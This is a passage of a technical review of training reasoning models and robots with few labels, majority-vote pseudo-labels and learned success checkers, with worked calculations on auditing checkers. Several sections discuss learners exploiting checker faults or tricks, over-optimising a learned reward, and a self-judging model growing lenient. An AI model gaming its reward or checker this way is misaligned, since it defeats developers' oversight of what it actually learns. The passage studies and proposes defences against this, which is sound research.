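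*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported significant gains from a single problem. Its example was selected deliberately, while Rahman and colleagues drew theirs at random within each level of difficulty. The random draw is better evidence about small sets in general, because choosing one good example can rely on information about all the examples that were rejected.

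### Reasoning that supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama, which saturates early, lacked faithful reasoning in mathematics. They call an attempt faithful if its reasoning contains the information needed to justify the final answer and is consistent with it, a test that STaR's squirrel answer would have failed. Far fewer of Llama's correct answers than Qwen's passed, as judged by a language model. Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's when a language model grouped them by meaning, so a lack of variety for GRPO to learn from does not seem to explain the early saturation.

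The explanation makes sense, because a checker that looks only at final answers fully rewards a memorised one. But faithfulness alone did not separate the models in the other two subjects. In science, nearly all the models scored high, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama were about level. Variety among *faithful* attempts was the measure that matched the results in all three subjects. With so few models to compare, I would treat it as a promising lead.

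The better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the model. The researchers fine-tuned the base Llama-3.2-3B model on 43,500 mathematical problems. One version learned from long reasoning traces with correct final answers, and another from only the final solutions to the same problems. They made a second pair in the same way, but first trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained all four versions with GRPO in three separate settings: with only eight problems, with majority votes as the reward, and with wrong reference answers for 70% of the problems.

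With eight problems, only the versions that had learned from reasoning traces improved substantially. The extra mathematical text made the improvement much larger, and the combination did best under all three kinds of weak supervision. With the wrong reference answers, the traces helped only when combined with the extra text. Fine-tuning on traces also made the reasoning more faithful and let the reward rise for longer, as the explanation predicts.

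The traces came to about 1 billion tokens and the solutions to 0.27 billion. Rahman and colleagues call the difference negligible compared with 52 billion, but for the two versions without the extra text, the traces provided almost four times as many tokens as the solutions. The quantity of training can't fully explain the results, though, because the version with the extra text but no traces still failed on eight problems.

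The instruction-tuned Llama gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 in the first experiment but did not improve in this one. The limit on answer length had risen from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, so part of the earlier gain may have come from learning to finish its answers within the shorter limit.

A developer with a weak learner would need more data than the eight problems. Llama could make good use of eight known answers only after it had been trained to imitate 43,500 demonstrations.

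### Steering a large unlabelled set

Labels can also help a developer decide which pseudo-labels to trust. Simply mixing the two kinds of data achieves little. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled problems and 3,000 unlabelled ones with majority votes, and it did no better than with the 1,000 labelled problems alone. Their method, TraPO, uses the labelled problems to select among the votes:

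1. During a warm-up, the learner trains only on the labelled problems. It also attempts the unlabelled ones, but does not train on them.
2. After each pass through the data, TraPO records a pass rate for every problem. For a labelled problem, this is the share of attempts that match the known answer. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that match the majority answer.
3. The sequence of pass rates for a problem is its trajectory. TraPO averages the trajectories of the labelled problems to get a reference.
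4. It compares each unlabelled trajectory with the reference by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers keep the same proportions.
5. It accepts the problems with the highest similarity, plus any others above a fixed threshold. Their trajectories join the reference average.
6. GRPO then trains on the labelled problems with their known answers and on the accepted ones with their majority answers.

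Suppose the reference pass rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. An unlabelled problem with pass rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has a similarity of 1, because its pass rates rise in the same proportions. A problem that stays at 0.6 has a similarity of 0.93, and one that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 has a similarity of 0.71.

A wrong answer whose share of the votes climbs from 20% to 60% would also get 1. The warm-up offers some protection because the learner is not yet rewarded for agreeing with itself, so growing agreement is more likely to come from better mathematics. But once TraPO accepts a wrong answer, training will push its share up. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that also requires a high pass rate and a stable history. That should remove some mistakes, but not a wrong answer that is popular throughout.

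These are average scores on a group of mathematical benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.0% |
| 45,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 38.2% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 39.2% |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled + 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% |
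| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

Used this way, 3,000 unlabelled problems were nearly as useful as 3,000 labelled ones. TraPO with 4,000 labels scored lower than full labelling on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%), and the averages tied, so the abstract overstates the result when it claims that TraPO wins on all benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also kept improving with TraPO, whereas training it without labels collapsed within tens of steps.

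### Comparing right and wrong attempts

Much the same team later reran TraPO on Qwen3-8B-Base in *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), with labels for 10% of the problems. Of the pseudo-labels TraPO accepted, 81.8% were correct, but it accepted only 12.3% of the correct ones available. The average pass rate across many problems rises smoothly, while the pass rate on a single problem often fluctuates even as the learner gets better at it. TraPO's lead over mixing in plain majority votes was 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 points in the original paper.

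GeoMin looks inside the learner instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. GeoMin takes the list for the last token of an attempt and rescales it to length 1, which leaves only its direction, $z$. On labelled problems it is known which attempts are right, so GeoMin can fit one distribution to the directions of right attempts and another to those of wrong ones. It uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere:

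$$f(z) = C(\kappa)\,\exp(\kappa\,\mu^\top z)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average direction, $\kappa$ measures how tightly the directions cluster around it, and $C(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1.

In an untrained model the two groups overlap. The first 100 of the 400 training steps therefore use only labelled problems, and GeoMin triples the weight of problems whose right and wrong attempts are hard to tell apart. After that, it takes a majority vote on each unlabelled problem and asks whether the vote fits the two distributions. Let $d_k$ be how much closer attempt $k$ lies to the right attempts than to the wrong ones, added up over the layers that separate the groups best. With $G$ attempts, the score is

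$$s = \frac{1}{G}\left(\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{majority}} d_k \;-\; \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{others}} d_k\right)$$

Suppose five of eight attempts agree. If $d_k$ is 0.4 for each of those five and −0.2 for each of the other three, the score is (2.0 + 0.6)/8, or about 0.33. If $d_k$ is instead −0.1 for each of the five and 0.3 for each of the three, the score is (−0.5 − 0.9)/8, or about −0.18. GeoMin fits two bell curves to the scores of all the unlabelled problems and keeps the problems whose scores more probably belong to the curve with the higher mean. It can therefore reject a popular wrong answer, but it then drops the problem instead of adopting the minority's answer.

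GeoMin selected pseudo-labels much better than TraPO did. It accepted 88.5% of the correct ones, and 89.5% of those it accepted were correct. The model's average score on the mathematical benchmarks rose from 29.5% before training to 47.9%, compared with 43.2% for the same labels plus plain voting and 46.7% for full labelling. With labels for only 1% of the problems, it reached 44.2%. GeoMin also beat TraPO on a Llama model, though that model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

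When Zhu and colleagues left out the second stage, which uses the unlabelled problems, the average fell by just 1.7 points, to about 46.2%. Training on a tenth of the labels, with extra weight on the confusing problems, therefore nearly matched ordinary training on all the labels. A fairer test of the claim that the method beats full labelling would give the fully labelled run the same extra weighting.

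### Choosing which problems to label

TraPO and GeoMin start with a fixed set of labelled problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead choose during training which problems to have labelled, up to 20% of them, and use majority votes as labels for the rest.

They value a label by how much it would change what the learner is taught. Let $A$ be the list of GRPO scores that a group of attempts would get with the true answer, and $\tilde A$ the list it would get with the vote. The corrective advantage gap is the distance between them:

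$$\mathrm{CAG} = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \tilde A_i)^2}$$

Take the earlier problem with the answers 7, 7, 12, 3, 9, 15, 20 and 31, where 12 is right and the vote picks 7:

| Answer | Attempts | Score with the vote | Score with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| 12 | 1 | −0.58 | +2.65 |
| 3, 9, 15, 20, 31 | 5 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The gap is about 4.4, out of a maximum of 5.7 for eight attempts. If no attempt had given 12, the true scores would all be zero and the gap would be 2.8. A label would then stop the learner from moving towards 7 but wouldn't give it a better answer to move towards. If all eight attempts had given the same wrong answer, both lists of scores would be all zeros and the label would change nothing in that round.

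Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so a developer can't use it to decide which labels to buy. The practical method, CARE, trains two small classifiers on the labels bought so far. One estimates whether the vote is right and the other estimates the gap, both using the spread of answers, the lengths of the attempts and the learner's internal activations. CARE keeps the most reliable votes, buys labels where the vote looks doubtful and the expected gap is large, and discards the remaining problems.

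These are average scores on six mathematical benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model:

| Source of the reward | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% labels at random, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% labels by true gap, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, 20% labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
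| All labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems was no better than labelling none, and training still collapsed. Training stayed stable with CARE, but CARE discards doubtful votes as well as targeting which problems to label, so targeting may not explain all of the improvement. Choosing problems to label by the true gap, and using votes for the rest, isolates the effect of targeting. This helped the two larger models but not the smallest.

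The wrong votes seem to have caused most of the harm. Wang and colleagues' model did better when trained only on the 20% of problems chosen at random for labelling than when it also trained on the votes for the other 80%. Hiding only the wrong votes also stabilised training. The choice of which problems to label still made some difference, since CARE did worse when it chose at random among the problems whose votes it had classed as unreliable.

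### Easier tasks first

If the learner never solves most of the labelled problems, an easier set may help more than a larger one.

Suppose a task takes ten steps and the learner gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. It completes the task in 0.6% of attempts, and about one in 21 groups of eight attempts contains a success. On a similar task with three steps, it succeeds 22% of the time, and 86% of groups contain a success. If practice on short tasks raises its accuracy per step to 90%, its success rate on the long task rises to 35% before it has trained on any long tasks. With a checker that accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures, this improvement would also raise precision on the long task, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes, from 10% to 91%.

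Training on easy tasks first works only if they use the same steps as the hard ones. Addition is an almost ideal case, and STaR's model learned to add shorter numbers before longer ones. Practice on word problems that need no algebra might not help a model solve ones that require it.

Harder tasks also have to replace the easy ones once the learner always solves them. *DE-Venus* describes the common practice of keeping only problems with an intermediate pass rate. Applying this filter only once, before training, permanently removes problems that the learner might be able to solve a few hundred steps later. Measuring the pass rates again during training would allow the developer to restore those problems.

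PivotTrace, a method also covered in *DE-Venus*, discards the problems the learner seems surest of, trains on the middle group without labels, and sends the most uncertain ones to human annotators. This is a sensible way to avoid wrong votes. But the learner may be unable to solve some of the uncertain problems at all, and for these an annotator would help more by writing out a demonstration than by supplying the answer.

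### Teaching a skill or releasing one

Eight answers are too few to teach much mathematics, so it seems more likely that the labels mostly bring out something the learner could already do.

The subject of the eight problems made little difference in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points on MATH-500 from eight mathematical problems and 32.3 from eight science problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.0 points on the same test from eight graph puzzles. The puzzles probably taught the model little that helps with algebra, except to reason in steps and put the answer where the checker reads it.

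In an even clearer case from *TRAPO*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially scored 18.2% on ARC-c, a multiple-choice test of school science. Guessing would score about 25%, since most questions have four options. The model scored 76.2% after training on 1,000 labelled mathematical problems, and 80.5% after training on unlabelled problems with majority votes. The mathematics can't have taught it the science, so it must have already known most of the answers and failed to give them in a usable form.

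The mathematical scores are open to the same doubt. In the *TRAPO* table, training without labels achieved nearly three-quarters of the gain from training with 45,000 labels. In the active-labelling study, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% on MATH-500 before training, lower than the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 40.5%. This suggests that the larger model's starting score understated its ability.

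After training on eight problems, Rahman and colleagues' models were also more likely to solve a test problem at least once in 16 attempts. This suggests that they had not just become more consistent, but 16 attempts is a small sample, and better formatting would also raise this success rate. The case that the model learned something new is stronger for Llama-3.2-3B, but it probably learned it from the demonstrations and the mathematical text, before reinforcement learning began.

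A study showing that a few known answers can teach a skill would have to start with newly generated tasks in a format the learner already handles well, but which it can't solve in thousands of attempts. The study could then label a few easier tasks of the same kind and test whether the learner can solve the hard ones after training on them. STaR's addition experiment comes closest, but the model had the right answer to every one of the many sums it practised on.

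## Training a checker from examples and keeping it accurate

A person can tell from a photograph whether a mug is on its coaster, but it is hard to write a program that can. Robotics researchers often got around this by adding sensors for specific tasks, such as a thermal camera to track a liquid or an accelerometer to show whether a door is open. A more general approach is to train a classifier on images that people have labelled as successes or failures. The classifier can then label the tens of thousands of images a robot records while it practises.

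The difficulty is that a classifier is dependable only on images like its training examples, and a learner keeps producing new ones.

### Success classifiers for robots

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, tested a learned success checker on a simulated four-legged robot that had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. They trained a classifier to tell 500 successful states from states that a randomly moving robot had reached, and used its output as the reward. After training, the robot finished 2.71 metres from the goal on average, barely closer than where it started. When they rewarded it for reaching the goal at least once, instead of for staying there, it finished 3.93 metres away, farther than where it started. A robot that moves at random runs into only a few kinds of failure, so the classifier had probably never learned to reject the rest.

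Their method, VICE, keeps training the classifier while the robot learns:

1. The learner attempts the task.
2. The classifier trains to tell the success examples from the states the learner has just visited, all of which count as failures.
3. The learner trains to reach states that the classifier rates as likely successes.

If the learner finds a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, that state becomes an example of failure in the next round. But the learner's real successes also count as failures. Suppose a kind of state makes up a share $e$ of the success examples and a share $q$ of the learner's states, and the classifier sees equal numbers of both. The best score it can give that state is $e/(e+q)$. A trick never appears among the examples, so its score falls to zero. A real success scores about 0.99 when the learner succeeds 1% of the time and 0.5 when it always succeeds. Real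 successes therefore stay ahead of tricks, but a fixed pass mark of 0.9 would start rejecting them once the learner succeeded more than about 11% of the time. A success of a kind missing from the examples scores zero however good it is. (VICE's own formula also includes the learner's probability of each action, which this calculation leaves out.)

These are the average final distances from the goal in three simulated tasks, over five runs each:

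| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Surprisingly, VICE beat the true signal on two tasks. The true signal was 1 inside the goal region and 0 everywhere else, so a robot that never got there learned nothing. The classifier's score tends to rise as the robot gets closer, so the robot can learn before it reaches the goal. Some of the benefit of a learned checker may therefore come from this guidance rather than from accuracy.

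VICE needed many examples, including 10,000 for the pushing task. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used only 80 per task on a real robot arm, but also had a person answer questions during training. At regular intervals, the system showed the person one camera image and asked whether it was a success. From the images collected since the previous question, it chose the one the classifier rated most likely to be a success. The more usual method, choosing the image the classifier is least sure about, worked poorly. False positives occur only among the states a classifier accepts, and those are the states the learner is trying to reach.

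The table shows success rates over ten trials per task:

| Task | VICE with questions | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The person answered between 25 and 75 questions per task, covering less than 0.5% of the robot's time steps. Without VICE, an answer of "no" taught the classifier to reject that image. With VICE, only the "yes" answers had an effect, because VICE already counts all of the learner's states as failures. The "yes" answers added new kinds of success to the examples. The perfect scores are less certain than they look, since a robot that fails a quarter of the time would still pass ten trials in a row about 6% of the time.

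Later robot systems kept using VICE. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one that gets its reward from images of the finished task. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) describes another that takes its success examples from the last moments of demonstrations. It also points out that, in the first rounds, the classifier can learn to tell a clumsy robot's states from successes much more easily than the robot can learn to succeed. The classifier can soon reject every state with near certainty, which leaves the robot with almost no guidance. The remedy is to regularise the classifier, which means limiting how sharply it can separate the two groups. Singh and colleagues did this by training theirs on blends of two images, with labels blended to match.

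### Predicting the steps left

A newer method gets both the reward and the success detector from a single prediction. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) started with PaLI, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on images and text from the web. They fine-tuned it on robot demonstrations to copy the demonstrator's next action and to predict how many time steps were left before the demonstrator reached the goal. The second task needs no extra labels, because each recording already shows when the goal was reached.

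Let $d(o,g)$ be the average number of steps the model predicts between the camera image $o$ and the goal $g$. The reward for an action is the fall in this number, and an attempt counts as successful when the number drops to a small threshold $s$:

$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g), \qquad \mathrm{success}(o,g) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ d(o,g) \le s$$

If the predictions over four images are 20, 14, 17 and 2, the three rewards are +6, −3 and +15. They add up to 18, the difference between the first and last predictions. Apart from the effect of discounting later rewards, a robot therefore gains nothing by moving away from the goal and back. This rules out tricks like one Fu and colleagues mention, in which a hypothetical vacuum cleaner dumps dirt on the floor to earn a second reward for collecting it.

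The robots then practised on their own. A frozen copy of the model calculated the rewards and decided when an attempt had succeeded, while another copy learned from those rewards. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that applying a threshold to the predicted number of steps was much more reliable than training the model to answer yes or no. The predictions can respond to small visual changes. In a peg-insertion task, the socket began to slip out of one gripper. The slip was barely visible in one of the four camera views, but the model's prediction immediately spread over a range of possible recovery times.

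Most of the experiments involved pushing blocks around a table:

| Setting | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, with 10% of the demonstrations | 45% | 75% |
| Real robots, with 20% or 80% of the demonstrations | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Simulation, with demonstrations from real robots | 22% | 59% |
| Real robots, pushing a banana instead of blocks | 63% | 85% |

In the first setting, practice added only a tenth as many episodes as the demonstrations had provided. Using eight times as many demonstrations instead of practice raised success only from 45% to 60%. On real robots, quadrupling the demonstrations without practice made almost no difference. Each of those experiments took about 20 hours on three or four robots. One person watched all the robots and put fallen blocks back on the table, but did not judge whether attempts succeeded.

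The robots learned to push a banana at its middle or tips, because it tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. They started with a model that had practised with blocks, but neither that practice nor the demonstrations included bananas. The checker therefore had to judge their attempts from what it had learned about blocks and from its pre-training. Pre-training clearly mattered, since robots whose checker came from a model that had learned about images and text separately did worse with 80% of the demonstrations than robots with the ordinary PaLI checker did with 20%.

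In the peg task, however, the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so more training would not have let a checker judge this from the images. The researchers added a bonus to the reward when the peg was fully inserted, which they could detect only because the task was simulated.

Success rates could also fall if training continued after they had peaked. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that the robots were over-optimising the learned reward, but have no reliable rule for when to stop training. They also note that demonstrations rarely include serious failures with no recovery, so the model has trouble judging them. As one remedy, they suggest labelling some of the robots' own attempts and training the checker on those too.

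### Learning from rejected attempts

STaR discarded the learner's many failed attempts, but *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used them to train a checker. The learner made 16 attempts at each problem in each of three rounds, and each attempt was marked right or wrong using known answers or unit tests. The learner trained on the right attempts, as in STaR, while the checker, a separate model, trained on pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same problem.

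That second model gives an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$ the score

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{V(y \mid x)}{G(y \mid x)}$$

where $V$ is the checker's probability of writing the attempt, $G$ is the probability given by the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training widens the gap between the scores of the right and wrong attempts in each pair. If 5 of the 16 attempts are right, they can form 55 pairs. If all 16 are wrong, the problem's reference solution can still be paired with each of them. A problem that is too hard to teach the learner anything can therefore still teach the checker.

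After training, the checker chose the best of 64 attempts at each test problem. With Llama 2 and Code Llama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, this raised accuracy over earlier methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Those ranges include comparisons with STaR-style models that had only one attempt, so part of the gain comes from extra computation. The checker also beat majority voting, a fairer comparison, on school word problems. Its lead shrank slightly with more than 64 attempts, perhaps because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong attempt that the checker overrates.

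Collecting the attempts over three rounds worked better than collecting the same number from the first model. This makes sense because later models make more convincing mistakes, which are better practice for a checker. But Hosseini and colleagues found no substantial gain when they also used the checker to select attempts during training. They tried this only on programming, where the checker ranked attempts that had already passed unit tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the checker could have replaced the tests.

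A later study suggests that wrong examples are important for training judges too. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning and then pick the better of two responses. The right choices came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. Before training, the model agreed with these labels 67.75% of the time. Training it only on reasoning that led to the right choice left agreement almost unchanged at 67.4%. When training also pushed it away from reasoning that led to the wrong choice, agreement rose to 73.9%. One likely reason is lucky guesses, which were also a problem in STaR, since a guess between two responses is right half the time.

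### From easy problems to hard ones

V-STaR's checker still depended on known answers, which may not exist for the hardest problems. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a checker trained on easy problems could judge hard ones. They trained their checkers only on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a dataset whose problems are rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. The checkers learned from labels on individual steps as well as on final answers. The researchers hoped that the steps in hard solutions would be similar enough to those in easy ones for the checkers to judge them too.

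To use a checker on a new problem, they multiplied its scores for all the steps in each attempt, then added the products for attempts with the same answer. Suppose three attempts give the answer 7 and score 0.2 each, while two give 12 and score 0.7 and 0.5. A majority vote picks 7, but the weighted vote picks 12, by 1.2 to 0.6. Weighted voting beat majority voting on level 4 and 5 problems, so the checkers transferred to some extent.

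A checker can also supply rewards for hard problems that have no known answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 34.0% on MATH-500, compared with 31.4% for the best model of that size that learned by imitating solutions from all five levels. Sun and colleagues also report that it beat reinforcement learning with known answers at every level, even though that method had more labels. However, nearly half of MATH-500 should be level 1 to 3 problems, so the overall score doesn't show how much of the gain was on hard ones.

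Level 5 problems come from the same kinds of contest as level 3 problems, and checkers may transfer less well between problems that differ more. The general-purpose judges that Zhou and colleagues tested often rejected correct answers to hard problems. Those judges had no special training on step labels, so the result isn't a direct test of the method, but it is a good reason to collect some labels on hard problems before trusting a checker on them.

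### How many labels an audit needs

The most important number to measure is usually the false-positive rate. Suppose people label $n$ failed attempts and the checker accepts none of them. A checker with a false-positive rate of $f$ would do this with probability $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

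With 300 failures, the bound is about 1%. If the checker accepts just one of the 300, it rises to about 1.6%.

Even 1% isn't low enough for a learner that succeeds on 1% of its attempts, because the checker's precision would be only about one half. This table shows how many failures the checker must reject without a mistake before the developer can be confident of 90% precision, assuming it accepts every success:

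| Base success rate | Highest tolerable false-positive rate | Labelled failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | about 2,700 |
| 5% | 0.58% | about 510 |
| 20% | 2.8% | about 110 |
| 60% | 17% | about 18 |

Labeling only the attempts that the checker has accepted takes much less work. If people examine 30 of these and find no failures, precision is at least 90% with the same confidence, whatever the base success rate. A learner that succeeds 1% of the time would have to make about 3,000 attempts to supply them, but people would examine only 30. Singh and colleagues chose images to label in a similar way, but they used the labels to train the classifier, so the labels couldn't also serve as an audit. Auditing only accepted attempts also doesn't measure how many successes the checker rejects.

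Both calculations assume that the labelled attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 failures came in groups of eight, each group from a single task, and the checker's errors within a group had the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite. The failures would then provide only as much information as about 64 independent ones, and the upper bound would be nearly 5%. Taking only one attempt from each task avoids this problem.

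A good audit result also applies only to the learner that produced the attempts. The checker in the earlier example accepts 70% of correct work, rejects ordinary mistakes and always accepts a certain trick. If 1% of a learner's attempts are correct and 0.1% use the trick, an audit of 300 failures has a 74% chance of missing the trick. After one round of imitating the accepted attempts, the learner uses the trick in one attempt out of eight.

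The trick is now easy to find, because a sample of 20 new attempts has a 93% chance of including it. Before training, the developer would have needed about 3,000 labelled failures to be 95% sure of finding it. It therefore makes sense to spread the labels over many small audits during training instead of using them all at the start. The developer should also save earlier versions of the learner, because by the time an audit finds a trick, training has already reinforced it. Repeated audits can also show whether the checker is missing more failures because the learner's mistakes have become more convincing.

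### Freezing, refreshing and co-evolving

A developer can deal with a changing learner in three main ways:

- Freezing keeps the same checker throughout training.
- Refreshing retrains the checker on the current learner's attempts, with new labels from a trusted source.
- Co-evolving lets the checker change along with the system it judges, with few or no new trusted labels.

Freezing the checker prevents the learner from lowering the standard. This worked well for Ghasemipour and colleagues in fairly short training runs. But any fault in a frozen checker stays there for the learner to find, which is one possible explanation for the decline they saw after the peak.

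Retraining the checker on new attempts can remove such faults, but someone has to label the attempts. The evidence for retraining is good where labels are easy to get. V-STaR's checker did better when trained on attempts from successive learners, and asking a person for labels made VICE more reliable on two of the three real robot tasks. Without asking, VICE can still update its classifier constantly, because it assumes that everything the learner does is a failure and so needs no new labels. This assumption becomes less accurate as the learner improves.

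Co-evolving needs the least human work, but a checker that changes without trusted labels may become lenient, as happened in Soft-SVeRL, where one model both wrote answers and judged them. *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with a fixed test. Its checker is a small program that combines a language model's scores on several criteria. Another part of the system proposes new versions of the checker, based on which criteria recent answers did worst on and how often the checker accepted revisions. A new version replaces the old one only if it does better on the test, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is a deliberately damaged copy of the other, for example with required content removed or an unsupported claim added.

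The system ranks checkers by their *worst* result on any type of damage. Suppose one checker picks the better answer in 95%, 95% and 55% of pairs for three types of damage, and another in 80%, 78% and 75%. The system chooses the second, even though the first has a higher average. This rule is also sensible for a training loop, because a learner trained against the checker will tend to exploit its weakest point.

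With Qwen3-8B, the method's answers were preferred to the model's ordinary answers in 59.00% of comparisons on open-ended tasks, where 50% would mean no improvement. On tasks with checkable answers, the average score rose from 36.06% to 38.48%. Most of the gain came from revising the current answer, and updating the checker added less. The model's weights never changed, so it had much less chance to learn to exploit the checker than a model in training would. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that success on artificially damaged answers may not carry over to the mistakes a model makes naturally.

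None of these studies compares all three approaches in the same training loop, but combining them seems most promising. A developer could freeze the checker during each round, retrain it between rounds on newly labelled attempts, and adopt the new version only if it also passes a test on older attempts. A checker trained only on recent failures may stop detecting a trick the learner has abandoned, and the learner could then use it again. Singh and colleagues guarded against this by drawing VICE's failure examples from the robot's stored experience instead of only its latest attempts.

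## Tasks where success can be computed

Some tasks need neither labelled answers nor a trained checker, because a computer can test an attempt directly. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm them, including a developer who never knew the answer. Each kind of test establishes something definite and leaves something else open:

| Task | Test | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
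|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | A program checks every step | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Write a program | Run it | What it does on those inputs | What it does on other inputs |
| Find an integral | Differentiate the answer numerically at random points and compare | The answer fits at those points, up to rounding | Other points, and whether the answer is in a useful form |
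| Move an object in a simulator | Read its final position | The object ended up in the right place | Whether it got there by luck, and whether a real robot could do the same |

The developer also has to specify which kinds of formula count as a "useful form", because an answer that merely restates the question, such as "the integral of f from 0 to x", would pass the numerical test.

Ordinary text can also serve as an answer key. Methods described by He and colleagues hide the next part of a document and reward the model for predicting it. They need no labels, but they check only whether the prediction matches the document, not whether the document is true.

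*BLAZER* (Das, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to write plans for nine robot tasks, such as stacking blocks and closing a jar. A simulator carried out each plan and checked the result, a test simple enough to run thousands of times. The researchers then fine-tuned the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 successful plans per task. Its average success rate rose from 25.3% to 83.2%, above the larger model's 77.0%.

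Using the larger model to write the plans avoided the problem of rare early successes. The small model could empty a container only 1% of the time, so it would have needed about 200,000 attempts to produce 2,000 successes. The larger model succeeded 40% of the time, so about 5,000 attempts were enough. On a real robot arm, where cameras had to estimate the objects' positions, the trained model succeeded 47.8% of the time on a different set of tasks, compared with 33.3% for the larger model.

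### Absolute Zero

Das and colleagues still chose the tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both invents small Python problems and solves them, and an executor, a program that runs Python code, checks its work at both stages:

1. The model writes a short function and an input. The function might return the second-largest distinct number in a list, with the input [4, 9, 9, 2].
2. The executor runs the function. It rejects the task if the code crashes, gives different outputs on repeated runs or uses a module on a forbidden list. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the task. Here it is 4.
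3. The model sees the task with one part hidden. It has to predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write a function that fits several examples.
4. The executor checks the answer. If the input was hidden, [1, 4, 7] is as good as the original, because it also produces 4.

When the model proposes tasks, it gets a higher reward for those it often fails to solve, but no reward for those it never solves. The executor's output is correct no matter how hard the problem is for the model, unlike the majority votes in R-Zero.

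A puzzle that passes the executor's checks may still teach nothing useful, so the benefit has to be measured on other tests. *Absolute Zero* reports a better average score in mathematics and programming than comparable models trained on human-written problems, including one trained on 457,000 mathematical and 27,000 programming problems. Its main models are from the Qwen2.5 family, though, so some of the mathematical gain may come from abilities they already had.

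### AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its users write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Lean was used to train AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaProof searches for proofs the way AlphaZero searches for moves. The kernel checks the proofs it finds, and AlphaProof's neural network trains on those that pass.

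A loop like this needs many theorems to practise on. A language model translated about 1 million ordinary mathematical problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were probably wrong, but this does little harm here. If the model writes "at least" instead of "at most", the result is a different problem, and possibly a false statement. AlphaProof can still practise on it because it tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and the kernel still checks either kind of proof correctly.

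AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) equates this combined result with a silver medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Accurate translation mattered much more here than in training, because the aim was to solve those particular problems.

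### Sending the majority answer to a proof checker

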